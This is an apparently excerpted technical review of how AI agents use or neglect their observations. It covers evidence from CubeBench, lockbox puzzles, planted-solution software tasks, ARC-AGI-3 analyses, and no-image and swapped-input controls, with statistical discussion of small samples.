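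A more relevant test would forbid code while giving the model a reward and the vertex view. If GPT-5 solved its 6 to 10 cubes under those conditions by writing programs that used the reward to guide a search, most of those successes should disappear without code. The published no-code results do not include this combination.

### How much twenty cubes can show

A 95% confidence interval shows roughly which underlying rates are compatible with a sample of only 20 cubes. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples, and treat the runs as independent.

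| GPT-5 condition | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| String, no reward | 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% |
| Vertex view, no reward | 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% |
| String, sticker reward | 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% |
| Vertex view, sticker reward | 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% |
| Vertex view, heuristic reward | 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% |
| Vertex view, ideal solver | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% |

The improvement in the vertex view with the sticker reward, from 1 cube to 10, is fairly secure. If the reward made no difference, a change that large would occur about 0.3% of the time. The corresponding figure is about 2% for the face reward, which raised the number to 8 cubes, and about 9% for the heuristic reward, which raised it to 6. The heuristic comparison is therefore weak on its own. GPT-5 also used the heuristic reward in the recorded vertex-view run.

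The evidence that the gap between views closed is weaker. With the sticker reward, the string view did better than the vertex view by 15 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point advantage for the vertex view to a 41-point advantage for the string. Without a reward, the gap is probably between 41 and 84 points. The data suggest that the sticker reward narrowed the gap, but they don't establish that it removed it. The sticker reward also shows the smallest gap of the three, so quoting it alone would exaggerate the effect.

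The same uncertainty applies to results that count against reward-only search. Under the heuristic reward, GPT-5 solved 13 cubes in the face view and 6 in the vertex view. A difference this large would occur about 6% of the time if the view didn't matter. With so many comparisons, we would expect one or two such differences by chance.

Every condition used the same cubes, which could have made the comparisons more precise. With results for individual cubes, an analyst could count how many GPT-5 solved in one condition but not the other, so unusually easy cubes would cancel out. Repeated runs would also help, because a model can solve a cube once and fail on it the next time. Gao and colleagues ran each cube three times with the best models, but only without a reward. In those runs, GPT-5's results declined gradually up to depth 4 with the string but had already dropped at depth 2 with the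 image views.

A similar breakdown by depth for the reward runs would help test whether GPT-5 was searching by reward alone. Such a search should solve nearly every cube at depths 1 and 2, whatever the view, and begin to fail only as the search gets longer. If GPT-5 failed many of the easiest cubes in the vertex view even with a reward, it was probably doing something else.

All of these results also come from one benchmark and from models released in 2025 or earlier. *Cube Bench*, a separate benchmark with a similar name, tests reading cube faces separately from choosing and carrying out moves. The strongest closed model it tested led on both but got worse as the cubes became more complex. This supports the view that images of cubes were difficult for models of that generation, although the five skills it tests do not include deciding whether to rely on an image or a reward.

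A newer model might read the vertex view reliably. The solver experiment would then be weaker evidence, because the model could solve a vertex-view cube using the image, the reward or both. The ICLR version of CubeBench does not show how such a model would behave, since its headline results are unchanged.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Gao and colleagues never tested the image views with the reward on and the image removed. Their released code offers four types of observation, none of them blank. It includes the exact cubes from the experiments and a setting for each reward, so another group could add the missing condition and compare the results with the published pass rates.

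## Other puzzles in which agents use or neglect what they observe

In an unusual combination, CubeBench gave GPT-5 a number that measured progress after every move, let it undo moves, and set no penalty for making thousands of them. Tests of agents on mechanical locks, software tasks and unfamiliar video games left out the progress number, so those agents could not search by it. These tests can't show whether GPT-5's behaviour on the cube would recur elsewhere, but they show how well agents use observations when they have little other guidance. That varies a great deal with the task, the model and the software around the model.

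### A mechanical lock with three kinds of input

A lockbox is a puzzle whose moving parts block one another. Biologists have used such boxes to study problem solving in cockatoos, raccoons and mice. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave one to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The box has two sliding joints and two rotating joints on a wooden panel. Each joint has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The model has to discover these dependencies by trying to move the joints, and it succeeds when the target joint moves.

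At each step, o1 received an observation, described it, named a joint and gave a short reason. A robot arm then tried to move that joint. Zenkri and Brock varied only the form of the observation, using a colour image, a colour image with depth, or an exact list of the joints' positions. They ran ten trials with each form and stopped every trial after 20 steps.

| Input | Solved | Average rate of misread outcomes | Misread outcomes in total |
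|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 8 of 10 | 21.7% | 22 |
| Colour image with depth | 8 of 10 | 26.8% | 35 |
| Exact positions | 8 of 10 | 4.9% | 6 |

Zenkri and Brock describe o1 as doing best with plain images and worst with exact positions, but it succeeded in eight of ten trials with each, and only the speed differed. The eighth success came by step 11 with plain images and by step 15 with exact positions, and each number depends on when a single trial ended. Eight successes in ten are also compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%, so the physical experiment is weak evidence that exact information hurt o1.

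The experiment shows that o1 made poor use of the exact positions. A hand-written strategy modelled on how people solve such boxes used the same list to solve every trial, 80% of them within nine steps.

Zenkri and Brock favor the explanation that the solutions were faster because o1 misread the images often enough to stop it from repeating itself, although an image may instead reveal something about the mechanism that a list of positions leaves out. They tested the misreading explanation in a simulated lockbox with no images, using the cheaper GPT-4o. After each action, the simulation reported the opposite of the true outcome with probability p. They ran 30 trials at each value of p from 0% to 60%, in steps of ten points.

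GPT-4o solved 7 of 30 trials (23.3%) when the reports were accurate. Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that when the noise level was p = 40%, then fell. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the peak is the best result from six noise levels.

The proposed explanation is that false reports break loops. If a joint doesn't move, an accurate report shows the model the same state as before, and the model may choose the same joints again. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions occurred twice in a trial. About 80% of trials had a loop when the reports were accurate, and the share was about a quarter lower at p = 40%. Success was less common where loops were more common (r = −0.69), but part of this correlation arises because failed trials use all 20 steps and so have more chances to contain a repeat.

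The reports influenced GPT-4o's choices, often for the worse, whereas GPT-5 neglected what it observed on the cube. If GPT-4o had ignored the reports, its success rate would have been about the same at every noise level. Instead, it did best at p = 40%, where a single report carries at most 1 − H(0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits of information about what happened (H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event), while an accurate report can carry a full bit. Its usual response to accurate reports was therefore worse than something close to guessing.

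o1 came closest to neglecting what it observed. In four of the ten trials with exact positions, it described a change that contradicted the text it had just received. This happened six times in all, too rarely to explain much of its performance. The simulation also cannot establish why o1 was faster with images, because it used a different model and no images. Zenkri and Brock offer the simulation only as evidence for a plausible mechanism, and they note that their models are no longer state of the art.

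### Newer models and hidden mechanisms

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on ten simulated kitchen tasks that each hide something the robot needs to know. In one, bolts lock a puzzle box and block one another in an unknown order. The agent sees three camera images before each decision. It has to judge for itself when it has enough evidence that it has finished and can press the SUBMIT button, which freezes the score.

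The best of the five models succeeded in only 23% of its 500 episodes. When Liu and colleagues tested the three strongest models on the separate physical skills and told them the hidden information in advance, the models could carry out most of the required actions. Most failures in the full tasks came from poor exploration and decisions, often because the agent stopped exploring too early. These agents lacked observations they could have gathered, whereas GPT-5 had an image available and searched without it.

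An agent that explores little may still have used its observations. *RoboQuest*'s puzzle box also exists as a text game, with sliders in place of bolts, and *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) compares several agents on one such box. The game's introduction described where the tip of each slider rested. A model with no extra training worked out the correct order from that description and submitted it without pulling any sliders. Another model, trained to imitate winning games, first pulled slider 1, which stopped after 5 millimetres because slider 2 held it. It then submitted a wrong order, which began with slider 6 even though slider 5 was holding it.

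### Solutions that agents find and leave alone

Software tasks provide a clearer case of neglect, though they are not puzzles in the ordinary sense. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted the complete answer to each task where the agent was likely to find it. This let them check separately whether the agent saw the answer and whether it acted on it, which a success rate alone does not show.

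The team used three existing benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents run errands in simulated apps, they added a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted a discovery when the file name or command appeared in output the agent received, and a use when the agent referred to it in one of its own commands.

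| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent discovered the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79% to 81% | 37% to 50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53% to 98% | 6% to 17% |
| AppWorld | 91% to 100% | 0.3% to 6% |

The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. The Terminal-Bench rates come from runs with a favourable prompt, which told the agent to investigate every file it discovered before continuing. gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of runs with that prompt and 23% with a basic one.

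The agents could have used the answer. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to look for the file and run it, the model did so in 95% of runs and completed 82% of the tasks, compared with 56% when it had to notice the file for itself. Acting on the observation therefore raised the completion rate by about 26 percentage points. The software agents' neglect is a plainer mistake than GPT-5's, because on a cube a few moves from solved, with free moves and a dense reward, the image could add nothing to a thorough search.

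An agent might also ignore a planted answer on purpose, because it suspects a trap or regards copying as cheating. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after discovering a solution that they did not follow up. This review found no case of suspicion, and an explicit preference for the agent's own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. The agent did not mention the solution in 50% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark.

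Deliberate avoidance probably explains little of the gap. When the team renamed the file to README.md, which doesn't suggest an answer key, the rate of use stayed at about 37%. GLM-4.7 was judging some of its own runs and could find only reasons that the agent had written down, but the team checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in all of them.

Several changes made agents more likely to use what they had found. Prompting gpt-oss-120b at the moment of discovery to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant raised the rate at which it used its discoveries on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 53%. The model also followed up 46% of its discoveries at high reasoning effort, compared with 18% at low effort.

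Giving gpt-oss-120b a dedicated file editor had the opposite effect. The model completed slightly more SWE-Bench tasks, 51% instead of 47%, but used the planted solution in 11% of runs instead of 17%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with a specialized tool use it immediately instead of examining their surroundings. GPT-5 could have behaved as it did on the cube for a similar reason, because make_move returned a number that suited a familiar kind of search program. This is only an analogy, since the two experiments used different models and tasks.

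*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) finds that agents know little about their environments mainly because they explore too little, and only secondarily because they fail to retrieve what they have seen. It attributes the limited exploration to the usual practice of optimizing agents to finish a task in as few interactions as possible. This is compatible with the finding of Engländer and colleagues, because they put their solutions where even a brief exploration would reveal them.

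### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 small turn-based games whose rules the agent must work out. Each game has several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, although some games allow only some of these actions. The prompt for the official tests tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do, which object it controls or what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed.

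The games reward a model only when it finishes a level. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model receives a text version of each frame and the number of its current level, but never sees its score. The Foundation aimed to exclude levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, although it allows easier opening levels. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20, for example, once in 355 attempts. A search that relied only on reward would have no guidance within a level and would depend on luck to finish it.

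The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent scores

S = (h / a)²

for that level, up to a maximum of 115%. To set the baseline, the Foundation ranks the people who completed the level from fewest actions to most and takes the person in the middle. If their number is even, it takes the one just below the middle, such as the third of four. If that person needed 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. Without the square it would score 10%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%.

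Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the total and the last contributes 5/15. Only actions that affect the game count, so an agent can reason or run its own calculations for any length of time without lowering its score.

The Foundation's official tests also stop an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline. In the 10-against-100 example, the agent would stop after 50 actions and score nothing. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)² = 4%.

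This scoring would heavily penalize the vertex-view cube run, in which GPT-5 called make_move 4,467 times. The score requires a human baseline, so the table shows results for several hypothetical ones.

| Hypothetical human baseline | Score for 4,467 moves | Official limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 moves | 0.002% | 100 moves |
| 100 moves | 0.05% | 500 moves |
| 447 moves | 1% | 2,235 moves |
| 894 moves | 4% | 4,470 moves |

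With a baseline of 20 moves, the limit would stop a systematic search while it was still trying pairs of turns. The run would fit within the limit only if a typical person needed at least 894 moves. An agent that could read the whole cube could avoid the penalty by copying the state into a program, searching the simulated cube without using any real moves, and then making only the moves of the solution.

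A penalty on moves gives an agent a reason to look before acting only if the agent knows about the penalty. OpenAI notes that models playing ARC-AGI-3 do not know how the benchmark scores them. The scoring formula therefore ranks wasteful agents lower without giving them a reason to change their behaviour. A low score also doesn't show that an agent ignored the frames, because an agent that studied every frame but drew the wrong conclusion could waste just as many actions.

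The winners of a 2025 preview competition show how an agent can use observations without understanding much of the game. StochasticGoose came first with 12.58%, using a small neural network trained to predict which actions would change the frame. Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71%, building a map of the states it had seen and the actions that connected them. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, both explored as many actions as possible, hoping to reach a winning combination by chance. They needed the frames to detect changes or recognize new states. Reward-only search uses less information than this, but neither agent needed to know what any object on the screen did.

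### What GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 noticed

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of these two models' runs to find out why they scored so low. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. People then checked the findings.

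In the most common failure, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture in the corner. Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key rotated the bucket, and by step 6 it had observed another key pour or dip the paint. It never combined these facts into a plan and scored 0%.

Both models also mistook the games for ones they already knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as a version of Breakout. The models based a theory of the whole game on a loose visual resemblance, then used their actions to test it.

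In cn04, Opus 4.7 found the right way to rotate and place a shape by step 23, but by step 60 it was pursuing a kind of progress in the top row of the screen that had nothing to do with winning. The environment supplied no progress score, so the model had in effect invented one from the image. GPT-5, by contrast, had a real progress score on the cube and made little use of the picture.

A genuine reward could also mislead the models. In ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough for the model to complete it in 37 actions. The sparse reward showed only that it had won, not whether its explanation was right. Level 2 depended on matching and pushing shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept a version of its old theory, clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

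Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a false rule and act on it, while GPT-5.5 generated more possibilities and was more likely to include the right one, but often failed to commit to it. In ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 identified that objects moved as mirror images, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize doesn't report how often each failure occurred, so the study is better evidence that these patterns exist than of how much each one matters. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so the analysis of that model relied on separate runs with a set-up that encouraged it to explain itself, which may have changed how it played.

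### Keeping what the frames reveal

Some of these failures may have come from the software around the models. OpenAI examined runs by its later model GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. A model could understand part of a game and then have to work it out again on the next turn.

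OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarizing older material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model. The headline comparison also changes both settings at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it avoids provider-specific settings in its official scoring to keep comparisons between models fair.

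On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the newer model's scores under two set-ups. The scores are for the semi-private games, a set of 55 that ARC Prize does not publish. The Standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter set-up preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

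| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort, the gap between the set-ups is 36 points. Both set-ups use the same model and games, so a failure to read the frames can't easily explain the lower scores. More likely, Astra often lost part of what it had worked out when it had to rely on its own notes. More effort raised the score a great deal in the Standard set-up but hardly at all in the other, where it was already close to the maximum.

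Astra also took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. An agent that ignored the frames could hardly do this, because random play rarely succeeds. Earlier practice on similar games might have reduced how much Astra needed to explore, but Astra would still have had to read the frames to know where the objects were.

According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its actions. Opus 4.7 missed this step in cd82. The two facts about the keys become useful once they are combined into a rule such as "turn the bucket to match the picture, then dip it", because an agent can use the rule to plan before it acts.

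### Pictures, grids and descriptions

The form of an observation can matter as much as its content. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave the first level of ls20 to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in several forms. When the model received the screen as a grid of 4,096 numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions, repeatedly ran into walls and failed. It needed 12 to 24 actions with an image of the same screen, 12 when it also had a written description of the layout, and 6 when it could write programs as well. The human baseline was about 10.

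Like o1 on the lockbox, Gemini did better with a picture than with exact symbols. Zenkri and Brock suggest that errors in reading the picture broke up o1's repetitive behaviour, whereas Banwait argues that a long list of numbers obscures which cells are next to each other. The lockbox's list of four joint positions does not have that problem, so each explanation may be right for its own puzzle. But Banwait ran only one trial in each condition, and the difference between 12 and 24 actions could easily be chance. The failure with the numerical grid is more striking, but it also comes from a single run.

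There is also evidence against Banwait's broader claim that perception, not planning, limits performance on ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation tested Opus 4.6 on a variant of the game tr87 with and without software built at Duke University, which let the model run Python code over its own history. The software raised the score from 0% to 97.1%, although the frames were in the same format. In another game, bp35, the score was 0% with or without the software. The Foundation concluded that the format was not limiting the models' performance. But the software may have helped Opus 4.6 perceive the game, since code can extract shapes and positions from a grid, so it is hard to separate perception from planning here.

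### Symbols that describe the puzzle and symbols that only name moves

A program full of symbols can look like reasoning about a puzzle whether or not it contains any information from the puzzle's image. What matters is what the symbols stand for. *Vis2State* (2026) provides a clear example of symbols that come from a picture. A model looks at a drawing of five water jugs and writes down how much each jug can hold, how much it contains and how much it should contain at the end:

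- capacities: 11, 9, 8, 4, 3
- at the start: 1, 1, 8, 3, 1
- at the end: 5, 0, 3, 3, 3

A program then searches for a sequence of pours and finds a solution in four moves. One solution of that length is to fill the fifth jug from the third, empty the fifth into the first, fill the fifth from the third again, and empty the second into the first. The amounts change as follows:

(1, 1, 8, 3, 1) → (1, 1, 6, 3, 3) → (4, 1, 6, 3, 0) → (4, 1, 3, 3, 3) → (5, 0, 3, 3, 3)

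The search can be as mechanical as GPT-5's search on the cube and may simply try every legal pour. But each step depends on numbers the model read from the drawing. If the model misread the fifth jug's capacity as 4, the program would calculate the wrong amounts after the first pour, and the plan could fail on the real jugs.

In the vertex-view cube run, GPT-5's program also used symbols, but they were the names of turns, such as F and R′, and the rewards that followed. No symbol recorded a sticker's colour or position, so a misread sticker could not have affected the search. Both programs are examples of symbolic search, but only the jug program searches a model of the puzzle that the agent built from an observation. GPT-5's program instead let the environment calculate the result of every move.

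Some methods fall between these two. Given the full string and no reward, GPT-5's programs needed the observation to recognize success but not necessarily to choose the next move. Blind Squirrel used observations somewhat more, since its map of game states recorded which actions led from one frame to another. Astra's rules make still more use of observations, because a rule about how an object behaves can also apply to states the agent has not yet visited.

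Symbols that an agent builds from observations can still be wrong. Banwait's own game-playing agent uses a program to describe each frame before the language model sees it. On 23 games he had not used to develop it, the program reconstructed every grid cell correctly, but its guesses about what the objects were for, such as which one the player controls, were right only 6% to 50% of the time. The agent therefore presents measured facts separately from guesses, and includes with each guess a single action that would test it. Opus 4.7's theory of teleportation in ka59 was also a guess based on what the model had seen, but the model treated it as a fact after one lucky win.

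## Tests of whether an agent uses its observations

An agent uses an observation if it would have acted differently had the observation been different. A single run can't show this directly, because it records only what the agent did with the observation it received. Signs of use in that record take little effort to collect but are easy to misread. Repeating the task with a changed input gives stronger evidence. Measurements inside the model can reveal information that never affects its behaviour.

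### Requests for observations

In CubeBench, the model receives an image only when the agent calls get_observation, so a log of these calls shows which moves an image could have influenced. The agent's code allows a more precise check, because a reader can trace the values that decide each move. In the vertex-view run, GPT-5's search program compared rewards and requested the image only after the search had stopped. No image could therefore have guided a move in that search, although an earlier image could have influenced GPT-5's decision to write the program.

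The log is much better at ruling out use than at proving it. An agent can request an image and then ignore it.

An agent's description of an image is weaker evidence that it used the image than its code is. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without showing them the images. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those the models wrote about real images.

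A tester can compare an agent's description of a cube with the cube's true state. A model that guessed the colours of the eight outer stickers on a well-scrambled face would get them all right about once in 1.7 million tries. The check is much less useful on a cube one turn from solved, because two of its faces are uniform and a model could guess that. Even a correct description doesn't show that the agent used it to choose a move.

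### Counting moves

An agent that knows the solution can finish in few moves, while one that has to search usually needs many. The difference is clearest on cubes one quarter turn from solved. There are twelve, one for each possible turn. An agent that ignores the image and always tries the turns in the same order will start with the right one on exactly one of the twelve. If it instead picks its first turn at random, it has about a 1.4% chance of starting correctly on four or more. Twelve short runs could therefore be good evidence that an agent reads the image.

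High move counts are harder to interpret, because GPT-5 searched heavily on short string tasks with no reward, where it had to read the string to know when to stop. A low count does not rule out search, because an agent can copy the cube into a program and search there without making real moves.

Success alone is the least informative sign that an agent uses its observations. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) tested models that drive a simulated car from images and compared them with simple policies. A policy that always chose to go slowly travelled 514 metres on average and crashed in 3.1% of episodes, while a hand-written controller that knew the exact positions of the other cars travelled 445 metres and crashed in 37.5%. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, chose to go slowly in 308 of 310 decisions and crashed in only one of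 twelve episodes, a good record that hardly required the camera.

### The first no-image controls

A no-image control repeats a task with the image removed, blanked or swapped. In 2018, researchers applied this control to agents in simulated houses. The standard task at the time was to walk through a house and answer a question such as "What color is the car?"

Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, built programs that answered from the question alone. One of them found the most similar question in the training set and returned its most common answer, which was right 48.5% of the time. The best agent that walked and looked scored 53.6% when it started ten steps from the object, but only 44.3% when it started fifty steps away. Answering without looking was easy on this test because all but 6 of its 933 questions also appeared in the training set.

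The walking agents' images apparently helped them navigate, even where the images did not help them answer questions. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) pointed out that the question-only method navigated no better than chance, while the other agents did much better.

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, extended the control to navigation by replacing one input at a time with zeros. In one task, an agent followed written directions through houses it had not seen in training. The full model reached the goal in 19.6% of cases and a version without vision in 22.1%. With a different training method, in which the agents followed their own choices and so saw more of each house, the full model reached the goal in 21.8% of cases and the version without vision in 13.9%. Thomason and colleagues recommended that researchers test each input separately, including language.

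These experiments used models trained without images, so they show how much of the task an agent can learn to do without them. Removing the image from a finished model such as GPT-5 instead tests whether that model can still do the task.

### Current models without images

Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ratio averaged 70% to 80% across six widely used tests. Lucky guesses account for part of this. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 60% with images would have a ratio of 42% if it guessed at random without them.

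Researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays without giving it the X-rays. On questions held back from training, it scored higher than every leading image model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, a result that luck does not explain.

The gain in accuracy from seeing the image also varies by subject, ranging from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026). On 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, though this count is generous because one correct model was enough.

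A model that scores well without images may still use them when they are available. Equal total scores with and without images can also hide large differences. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked a model 800 questions about routes through simulated houses. The model answered without images, with images from its own attempt to reach a target, or with images from the correct route.

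| Questions about | No images | Own attempt | Correct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object went out of view | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| Whether an object was present | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Which room an object was in | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| All eight types | 45.4% | 45.5% | 57.4% |

With images, the model never reached its target in 200 attempts, and its overall score was almost the same as without them. The totals alone would suggest that the images changed nothing, but scores on particular types of question differed by as much as 25 points. Some of that difference may come from the prompt, since only the version without images named the target room.

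Garg and colleagues also found that a model could benefit from the images without using their content. In 69 of the 116 questions about how many rooms the robot had entered, the number of images supplied from the correct route equalled the answer. A program that only counted the images would have scored 59.5%. Removing the images also removes this clue, so a drop in accuracy would not prove that the model had used what they showed. Replacing them with the same number of blank images would be a better test.

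### Blank, noisy and swapped images

De Curtò and colleagues gave each model the same prompt with eight kinds of input and compared the actions it chose with the one it chose for the true image.

| Input | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| True image | The reference |
| True image again | How often the model changes its answer at random |
| Plain grey image | Whether it reads the image at all |
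| Random coloured pixels | Whether it uses any content |
| Another image from the same kind of scene | Whether it uses this particular image |
| An image from a different kind of scene | Whether it uses the general setting |
| No image | Whether the prompt is enough |
| Mirrored image | Whether it distinguishes left from right |

Repeating an image shows how often a model changes its action even when the image stays the same. One model changed its action 79% of the time when it received the same image twice, and 77% of the time when it received the grey image. The difference is about −2 points, so the grey image had no detectable effect. Without the repeated image, the 77% rate could be mistaken for strong dependence on what the model saw.

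Refusals can mislead in the same way. An agent that stops working when given a blank grey image may have detected only that something was wrong. Another model gave unusable answers to 54 of 144 blank images but to only 1 of 144 real ones, yet among its usable answers, the choice of action did not depend on the image.

Models can respond differently to a missing image than to a noisy one. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave models the option of answering "unknown". Gemma-12B and Qwen3-32B never chose it when the image was missing, but they chose it for 78% and 81% of heavily noisy images, respectively. A tester who tried only one of these conditions could misjudge how either model responds to lost information.

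In the mirror test, the image is reflected across the direction of travel, and a model that decided to go left should now decide to go right. None of the six models that de Curtò and colleagues ran locally switched correctly in more than 13.4% of the cases that tested it. The images contained enough information to pass, because a conventional program measured the distance to the car ahead from the same images with an average error of 9 centimetres and passed the mirror test perfectly.

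Mirroring is less suitable for a cube, because the mirror image has an arrangement of colours that the real cube can't have. An image of a different cube is a better choice because it looks normal and requires different moves.

No control works if the task is too easy or the sample too small. *GroundBench* (2026), which tests whether models know how to use parts of objects, left one group of objects out of its no-image control because always giving the most common answer was right every time. On the other 19 objects, GPT-5 mini's results changed so little that the control was uninformative for that model. Cubes at depths 1 and 2 are too easy in this way, since a thorough search guided by the reward should solve all of them whatever the image shows.

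### Changing the reward

Removing the reward tests whether the agent needs it. When Gao and colleagues did this, GPT-5 solved only one vertex-view cube, so most of its successes with a reward seem to have depended on it. The agent could have needed the image as well. The test also can't show whether the reward helped by guiding the agent's moves or by confirming that the cube was solved.

A more revealing change is to use two cubes with different scrambles. The environment applies every move to both, but it calculates the reward from cube A and shows the agent cube B. No sequence of moves can solve both at the same time, because the same moves take different starting states to different final states. An agent that follows the reward will solve A, while one that plans from the image will solve B.

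Solving A would not be a mistake for an agent told that the number measures progress, because it has good reason to trust the number. An agent that notices the conflict may also give up and solve neither, in which case its written comments would be more informative than the outcome. False feedback can also have side effects, as in Zenkri and Brock's simulated lockbox, where it improved GPT-4o's success rate, apparently by breaking up repetitive behaviour.

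### Comparing probabilities

An image can influence a model without changing its final answer. *Seeing without Looking* found that a model could keep the same top answer even when changes to the image substantially weakened its internal support for that answer. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can measure this influence.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, compare the probability of a response when the image is intact with its probability when most of the image is covered:

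r = π(o | q, I) / π(o | q, I_mask)

Here o is the response, q is the question, I is the image, and I_mask is the same image with, for example, 60% of its patches hidden. The average of log r over the responses that the model gives to the intact image is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = E[log r] = D_KL(π(o | q, I) ‖ π(o | q, I_mask))

D is zero when covering the image does not change the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the image, and 0.5 each with the image covered. Dividing each probability with the image by the one without it gives 1.8 and 0.2, so D = 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 ≈ 0.37. D measures how much the model's confidence depends on the image, not whether its most likely answer is right.

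*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) makes a similar comparison for each token, with the image removed completely. A per-token test would suit a puzzle agent, because a long description of the cube may depend heavily on the image while the search program that follows does not. The most important tokens are those that specify a move or determine how the program will search.

The measure counts any change in the probabilities, including changes that occur because an odd-looking image confuses the agent. It also requires the probability of the same response under both images, so it can't be calculated from the published GPT-5 traces, which contain only text.

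### Training models to use the image

Wang and colleagues also used the divergence as a training objective. They began with GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model earns the training reward for a correct final answer, whether or not it read the image properly. They examined 200 wrong answers from a small model trained this way and attributed 67% to misreading the image.

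They then added D to the objective, so that training also favoured responses that depended on the image. Average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Perception errors fell by 30.5%. The paper's largest gain in overall average accuracy, 17.5% in relative terms, is less convincing because it was measured against a model whose training had broken down in its later stages.

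A model can also increase the divergence D without getting better at perceiving images. D has no upper limit, so giving it too much weight made training collapse, and one collapsed model filled its reasoning with unrelated words. Training collapsed faster with completely black images. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term that penalizes the model for spreading its probability too widely under either image. A high D is therefore weak evidence of good perception in a model trained to maximize it.

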